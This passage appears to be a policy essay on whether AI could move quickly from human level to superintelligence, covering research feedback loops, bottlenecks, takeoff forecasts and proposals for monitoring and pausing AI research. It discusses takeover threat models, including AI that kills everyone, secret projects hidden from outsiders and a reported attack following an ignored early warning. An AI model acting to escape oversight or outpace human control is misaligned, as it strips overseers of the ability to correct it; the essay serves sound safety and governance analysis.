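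Software alone could drive an intelligence explosion if useful experiments don't have to grow along with the largest training runs and returns to research are high enough. If experiments do have to grow, such an explosion would require progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Better algorithms wouldn't remove this bottleneck, since they would make experiments and full training runs more efficient in the same proportion. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size wouldn't remove it either, unless researchers kept finding ways to learn from even smaller ones.

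The data are too limited to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

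Other evidence is also mixed. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this. But a company that ran only small experiments might have underrated the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its gains are relatively small without a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could investigate by randomly varying how much staff and computing power research teams get. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing power.

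More hardware would relieve the shortage, and better AI would help to pay for it. The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. But adding hardware depends on building data centres, and on people accepting them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Data and feedback

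Language models may run short of new text to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Paying experts to demonstrate good work may not help much once AI is better than the experts.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found another source of training data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks them, and the model learns from the ones that succeed. This works well because checking is fast, cheap and reliable. If testing a program takes a minute, a model can try and learn more than 1,400 times a day. If testing a drug takes a year, running a thousand trials at once produces more results, but anything that depends on those results still has to wait a year. Good management is hard to check because a company may do well for reasons that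 have little to do with its manager's decisions.

AI research is much closer to programming than to biology, because AI systems can change some code, train a small model and see whether the change helped. A shortage of data might therefore do little to slow AI systems' improvement at AI research, but greatly slow their improvement at biology or management. Ord adds that training data especially lacks knowledge that people can't put into words or that depends on a particular situation.

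People disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Some gains from data, such as those from filtering poor text out of a training set, can happen only once. Others come from creating new problems for models to practise on, and AI could do more of that work itself. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an opposing argument that most new algorithms have in effect stretched the available data. If so, a data shortage would matter less.

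### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do everything except 10 days' worth of the work. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it goes only ten times as fast. If people have to do a share u of the work and AI does the rest s times as fast as they did, the overall speed-up is:

1 ÷ (u + (1 − u)/s)

| Share of work left to people | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
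|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A research company that had automated 90 percent of its work might speed up no more than tenfold, however fast its AI became, because the other 10 percent would take as long as before. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress at today's pace into a year, so this limit would protect people only if a much larger share of the work resisted automation.

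The limit is also less strict if doing more of one kind of work can partly make up for doing less of another. A team short of people with good judgement might run more experiments instead. Tadepalli's model allows for this, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, research output could reach at most about 370 times what people achieve alone, instead of ten times. Getting close to that maximum would take a huge amount of computing power.

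The share of work left to people could also keep shrinking. Each time it halves, the maximum speed-up in the simple calculation doubles, from 10 to 20 to 40. Chan and colleagues describe a July 2026 paper in which Davidson and others found that if automation advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware research, an explosion could in principle happen even though some tasks remained bottlenecks. In Tadepalli's model, which covers software alone, progress can similarly accelerate even though AI never automates all research.

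These results show that one task that is hard to automate would not necessarily prevent an explosion, but they don't show how fast automation will advance. Chan and colleagues say there is no good evidence on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow the rest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, present systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a piece of software more efficient, but they solve few complex debugging problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

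This unevenness could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing needs to almost nothing would nearly double overall efficiency, and then progress would stall. A spurt could also end because little room for improvement remained. A program that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can become only twice as fast. While it lasted, a spurt might be hard to tell from the beginning of an explosion.

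### Long training runs

Some work takes time no matter how many researchers are available. A large training run, for example, can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new model trained from scratch, a company could complete at most about four rounds of improvement a year. It could partly make up for this by making each new model much better than the last.

Chan and colleagues describe two ways around the delay. Developers can improve an existing model with further training instead of starting again. They can also make training more efficient, so a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. But if a company uses an efficiency gain to train a better model, it can't use the same gain to finish earlier. Nobody knows how much time either method could save.

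Some rounds of improvement are much shorter. In Ord's example, an AI system can take seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. He expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. At the other extreme, developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

### Why the length of each round matters

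The growth equation assumes that AI improves continuously, and when r is above 1, it implies that AI would become infinitely efficient by a definite date. Ord shows that this result depends heavily on the assumption of continuous improvement. He compares AI research to a microphone picking up its own speaker. Although the sound seems to swell smoothly, it gets louder in steps because each increase has to travel back to the microphone. A step lasts about a tenth of a second if the speaker is 30 metres away, but could last months in AI research.

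If each round of AI improvement takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so AI cannot become infinitely capable by that date, however large the gains are. It could do so only if the rounds shortened towards zero quickly enough. Rounds lasting 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit.

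Ord takes an example that works from Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings would fit into the first four years. Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

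| Doublings completed | Increase in speed | Years without a minimum | Years with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16-fold | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | About 1,000,000-fold | Just under 4 | 7.75 |

The minimum does not affect the first four doublings. After that, speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year, instead of becoming infinite.

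Growth can be faster than exponential even with a fixed minimum time per round, as long as each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in the first year and about 260,000-fold in the second, but it would remain finite at every date.

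Ord thinks an explosion would probably pass through several phases. Progress would speed up while AI made each round shorter, then become rapid exponential growth once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. That limit might come from the type of chip, the type of algorithm or the available data, so the process could stop well short of the greatest intelligence possible.

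Ord's result removes the most extreme predictions, but it offers little support for premise 3, because the argument for a short step doesn't require infinite growth. He warns that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress and many of the same dangers.

### What AI companies have measured so far

The best attempt to judge whether AI research is already accelerating by itself comes from Cunningham and colleagues. Their comparison of a 9 percent gain in research productivity with a 15 percent threshold uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate the threshold as follows:

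1. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and research effort also grows about threefold. The return to research is therefore ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.
2. Across past models, the index has risen by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect.
3. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 15 percent.

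The 9 percent comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. In another survey, by METR, technical workers estimated a gain of between 1.4-fold and twofold, and twofold would be only about 4 percent per point. Research also speeds up less than the staff do, because much of the research budget goes on computing power. However, the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year. The current figure could be higher if newer models add more per point than older ones did, as Cunningham and colleagues expect.

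The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. One that covers every stage of development puts the rate at tenfold a year, which gives a return to research of 2.1 and a threshold of about 7 percent, which the 9 percent would already exceed. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year gives a threshold of about 18 percent. It is reasonable to conclude that the loop is probably not yet sustaining itself, but not to treat the gap between 9 and 15 percent as a measured safety margin.

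Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also measures the share of work AI did, not how much faster research became. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps with the remaining work, but the twenty-six-fold rise in AI's share doesn't mean that research sped up by anything close to that much.

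| Self-reported measure | Company | Change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | Anthropic | From low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026 | How much the code improved AI |
| Lines of code added per engineer per day | Anthropic | About eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | Whether the extra lines were useful |
| How often AI made better research decisions than people | Anthropic | From 50% for 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 | How much the better decisions sped up research |
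| Share of research compute spent running AI for coding | OpenAI | 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 | What the company gained from it |

All four measures rose sharply, and some of this has probably made research faster. But companies can increase the first two simply by letting AI write more code. The last measures spending, and its 100-fold increase may have started from a very low level.

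In Tadepalli's October 2026 model, knowing how quickly efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs combined. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on spending to run AI researchers, although it would grow fastest if AI took over the research.

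## How long the step is expected to take, and what the time could be used for

Nobody can yet calculate how long AI would take to get from human level to superintelligence. Forecasts range from hours to decades, partly because they use different start and end points. Few cover exactly the interval in premise 3.

### Hours, weeks or two years

In 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that AI would leap ahead within weeks or hours, counting from the point where it could keep improving itself. He allowed some number of years for AI to reach that point. After that, he thought, it would either stall or take off violently. A gradual climb would require the gains from self-improvement and the diminishing returns to balance almost perfectly, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

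Ten days later he loosened the prediction. In a post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he said his core argument did not depend on a one-week takeoff and would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, so he considered the whole range narrow on a machine's timescale.

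Hanson replied that if people could see the AI after one year of a two-year takeoff, they might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". They were already arguing about premise 3, and both recognized that two years would help people little if they didn't know the takeoff had begun.

Hanson objected mainly to the idea that one small project could leap ahead of everyone else. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team used its own computer tools to build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to a dominant position. Hanson thinks most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like that, the leading project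 will stay fairly close to its rivals, and outsiders will see progress in many places at once.

Few people now defend the original version. In a later discussion, one commenter estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end AI chips would build a system that went from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks.

### Christiano's test

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that progress would be more gradual. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the world, so extremely intelligent AI would arrive when the world was changing fast.

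Christiano also proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts records a companion version, in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be unlike anything in economic history. He thought it would probably take years, not decades, to go from AI that could produce growth of 50 percent a year to AI that could produce 100 percent. That is not very far from two years, a timescale on which Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold.

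Economic output is an awkward measure of AI progress, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on the economy until just before transforming it. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of output and grows tenfold a year while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Total output grows by 9 percent in the first year, 83 percent in the second and about 450 percent in the third. It would double within one year before it had ever doubled over four years, so the takeoff would count as fast even though AI had grown at the same rate throughout.

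Yudkowsky objects that the test may never give a result. He expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone, in which case output would never double in a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, argues that people could lose control of events before growth speeds up at all. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70 percent in the intuitive sense but about 85 percent by Christiano's test. The test also has a practical fault for anyone hoping to use the interval, because it can confirm a slow takeoff only after a four-year doubling, when those four years have already passed.

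Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the matter again in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third, so he was much less certain than "slow takeoff" suggests. They struggled to find events they disagreed about that would happen soon enough to test their views. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put this at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. Two AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

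Yudkowsky won, but because the two forecasts were 16 percent and 8 percent, the outcome favours his view by only two to one. The forecasts also concerned the date of a single achievement, not the time between human-level and superhuman AI. Someone who later reread part of the debate thought Christiano had done slightly better overall, because he had expected more investment and revenue before human-level AI, and steadier progress in programming.

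### Forecasts of the interval

Two surveys have also asked experts how long the step would take. Müller and Bostrom asked experts to assume that machines could do most professions as well as a typical human, and to estimate how soon machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. In 2022, AI Impacts asked AI researchers a stricter question, which assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within thirty years.

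These answers deserve limited weight. Sarma and colleagues report that asking the same question in different ways can shift researchers' dates for human-level AI by 10 to 15 years. The median date for high-level machine intelligence also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 survey and the next one a year later. Opinions about the interval may have gone out of date just as quickly.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses an economic model instead. It estimates the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could do all of them. That time depends mainly on how much more effective compute the end point needs than the start, and on how quickly effective compute grows. If the end point needed ten thousand times more and growth stayed at tenfold a year, the period would last four years. In the model, AI also speeds up research on chips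 and software, which shortens the period. Davidson's median was about three years, and he thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year. He distinguishes what AI can do from its effect on the world, and he acknowledges that his start and end points are somewhat arbitrary.

*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes a shorter step. AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. The 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues is also relevant, although it ends with faster research rather than a particular level of intelligence.

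| Forecast | Clock starts when AI can | Clock stops when | Time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Keep improving itself | It is far ahead of everything else | Weeks or hours | Argument |
| Müller and Bostrom | Match a typical person in most professions | It greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 | Survey |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Beat human workers at every task, at lower cost | It is vastly better at all professions | 60% within 30 years | Survey |
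| *Takeoff speeds report* | Do 20% of cognitive tasks | It can do all of them | About 3 years | Economic model |
| *AI 2027* | Program better than anyone | It is superintelligent | About 9 months | Scenario |
| Chan and colleagues | Do all AI research | Research is ten times as fast | About 17 months | Growth equation |

### The same events, timed differently

Suppose AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in year 0. It programs better than anyone in year 1, matches a typical person in most professions in year 2, does all cognitive work in year 3, and far outperforms every human in year 5. Forecasters who agreed on all these dates could still report very different intervals, depending on which milestones they measured between.

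| Clock starts when AI | Years until it does all cognitive work | Years until it far outperforms every human |
|---|---|---|
| Does 20% of cognitive tasks | 3 | 5 |
| Programs better than anyone | 2 | 4 |
| Matches a typical person in most professions | 1 | 3 |
| Does all cognitive work | 0 | 2 |

A less demanding definition of human-level AI gives a longer interval before superintelligence because AI meets it sooner. People who expect "AGI" within a year or two often use such a definition, which makes the takeoff they predict sound slower than it is. For example, in July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". If superintelligence arrived in mid-2033, the interval would be nearly five years by the first definition and less than one by the second.

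Differences in definition cannot explain all of the disagreement. The median answer in the 2022 survey implies a 40 percent chance that vastly superhuman AI would take more than thirty years to follow, even when the starting milestone is very demanding. No choice of milestones would reconcile that with a takeoff of a year or two. Sarma and colleagues also find that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions. Much of this disagreement is about the quantities in the growth equation and the bottlenecks it leaves out.

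### Whether takeoff has already begun

If AI reaches human level in different abilities at different times, the interval has no single obvious start. It could begin when AI first overtakes people at something important, when it matches them on average, or when its last weakness disappears. These moments could be many years apart.

Some observers therefore say that takeoff has begun, because AI already beats most people in several fields and makes programmers and mathematicians more productive. Others reply that the world economy shows no sign of the transformation that was expected to precede takeoff. Both groups can be right about the facts. Even Chan and colleagues, who want governments to watch for the onset of an intelligence explosion, concede that it is hard to define precisely.

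A government could avoid the argument by choosing measurable triggers in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, plans based on a distant arrival would need revising. Anthropic's self-reported share has risen so quickly this year that a company could pass the second trigger between two annual reviews, but no outside body measures this share across companies.

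### Learning from lesser failures

The hopeful case for premise 3 is that weaker systems will cause smaller disasters first, and that people will investigate these disasters, repair the faults and write better rules before stronger systems arrive. This is one reason to prefer a gradual takeoff, even if it starts soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this position to understand thinking at OpenAI, and finds it stronger than expected.

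The Hugging Face attack shows how such learning can succeed and fail. OpenAI had an early warning, but it resumed testing within days and the trouble returned. People learned much more from the attack itself, because outside investigators examined it and published their findings in late August. That took about six weeks. If AI were progressing ten times as fast, those six weeks would bring more than a year of progress at today's pace, and the findings might describe systems no longer in use.

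AI could also speed up some of the response. It might help with safety research, find and repair weaknesses in software, or help officials compare policies. A short interval might then be enough for as much of this work as a long one allows now. But Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. A legislature still has to debate a bill, and a factory still has to make each dose of a vaccine. The interval is therefore likely to be most useful for digital defences and least useful for anything that needs public consent or construction.

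They conclude that governments should make many of these preparations beforehand. Their list includes emergency plans for several kinds of crisis, medical defences against engineered diseases, rules for governments' own use of AI, and war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners already prepare for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on how likely it is.

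A gradual takeoff may also make people less careful. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* contrasts it with the first atomic bomb test, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. That danger had a clear threshold, so there was an obvious moment to stop and check. When capabilities rise in small steps, researchers may not examine each one closely, because it looks much like the last. The post calls this a guess based on very few examples. The guess fits OpenAI's response to that early warning, which staff treated as a fault they could fix before carrying on.

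### Jumps, secrecy and competition

Ord warns that if AI speeds up AI research, each release could be a much larger jump than before, leaving society no chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do. If a company released a model every six months while research ran at ten times today's pace, each release would represent about five years of progress at today's pace. Any smaller failures of the systems in between would happen inside the company, where society could not learn from them.

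Those systems would be in use during that time. Chan and colleagues note that companies use AI for internal research before anyone outside sees it, and that they could automate a great deal without outsiders knowing. Current reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure. A company may therefore be able to carry out Yudkowsky's secret two-year project just by saying little about its research.

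Chan and colleagues propose standard reports to governments and auditors on how much research AI does and how fast it is improving. Independent evaluators could also test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. These measures would let more people know that the interval had started, though they would not lengthen it.

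Competition makes companies reluctant to use any extra time for caution. A company that stops to investigate a failure gives its rivals time to catch up. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly released models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The leading company could then pause briefly without losing first place, but it would also have much more to gain by continuing, and its rivals would have a stronger reason to take risks.

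### Whether development could stop at human level

If the interval were too short, people might try to lengthen it by holding AI at roughly human level, or at least by slowing its progress. Ord lists several ways to restrict AI that improves AI, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on particular methods. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might have to meet conditions, such as reliably monitoring automated research, before continuing. They also want authorities to be able to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and they want tools developed for checking that companies and countries keep any agreement.

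A speed limit would be less drastic than a halt. In the earlier worked example, a rule that made every doubling of AI's efficiency take four months would lengthen the time for fifteen doublings from a little over two years to five years. AI would still become superhuman, but legislatures and safety researchers would have more than twice as long to prepare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this commitment. That step was the easiest to promise because evaluators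 can observe a company without slowing it, while the other two require rivals to cooperate.

Some of the people whose agreement would matter are unconvinced. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns on its own. The US president rejected the idea of restraint, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. A binding limit on most of the leading companies is hard to imagine without the US government's support.

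Some people who take the danger seriously also raise objections to slowing down. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the power to pace research, for instance by slowing every company except one it favoured. Delay would postpone new medicines and other benefits. A country that slowed down alone might let another take the lead, so a slowdown depends heavily on whether each side can verify what the other is doing.

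Another difficulty is that AI's abilities are uneven, so there is no single human level at which to stop. A rule based on average ability could allow a system that was already superhuman at AI research or at breaking into computers. A rule that stopped development once AI surpassed people at anything important would come too late, because AI has already done so. Limiting specific abilities would make more sense, starting with AI research, because that is the ability that shortens the time between human-level and superhuman AI. But the same skills make AI useful for ordinary programming, so companies would resist giving them up.

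Any halt would also become harder to maintain over time. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, a developer would need less than half a percent of the original amount after five years. Many more companies could then train a system that only a few could train when the halt began. Regulators would have to restrict research on better methods as well, or monitor ever smaller collections of computers.
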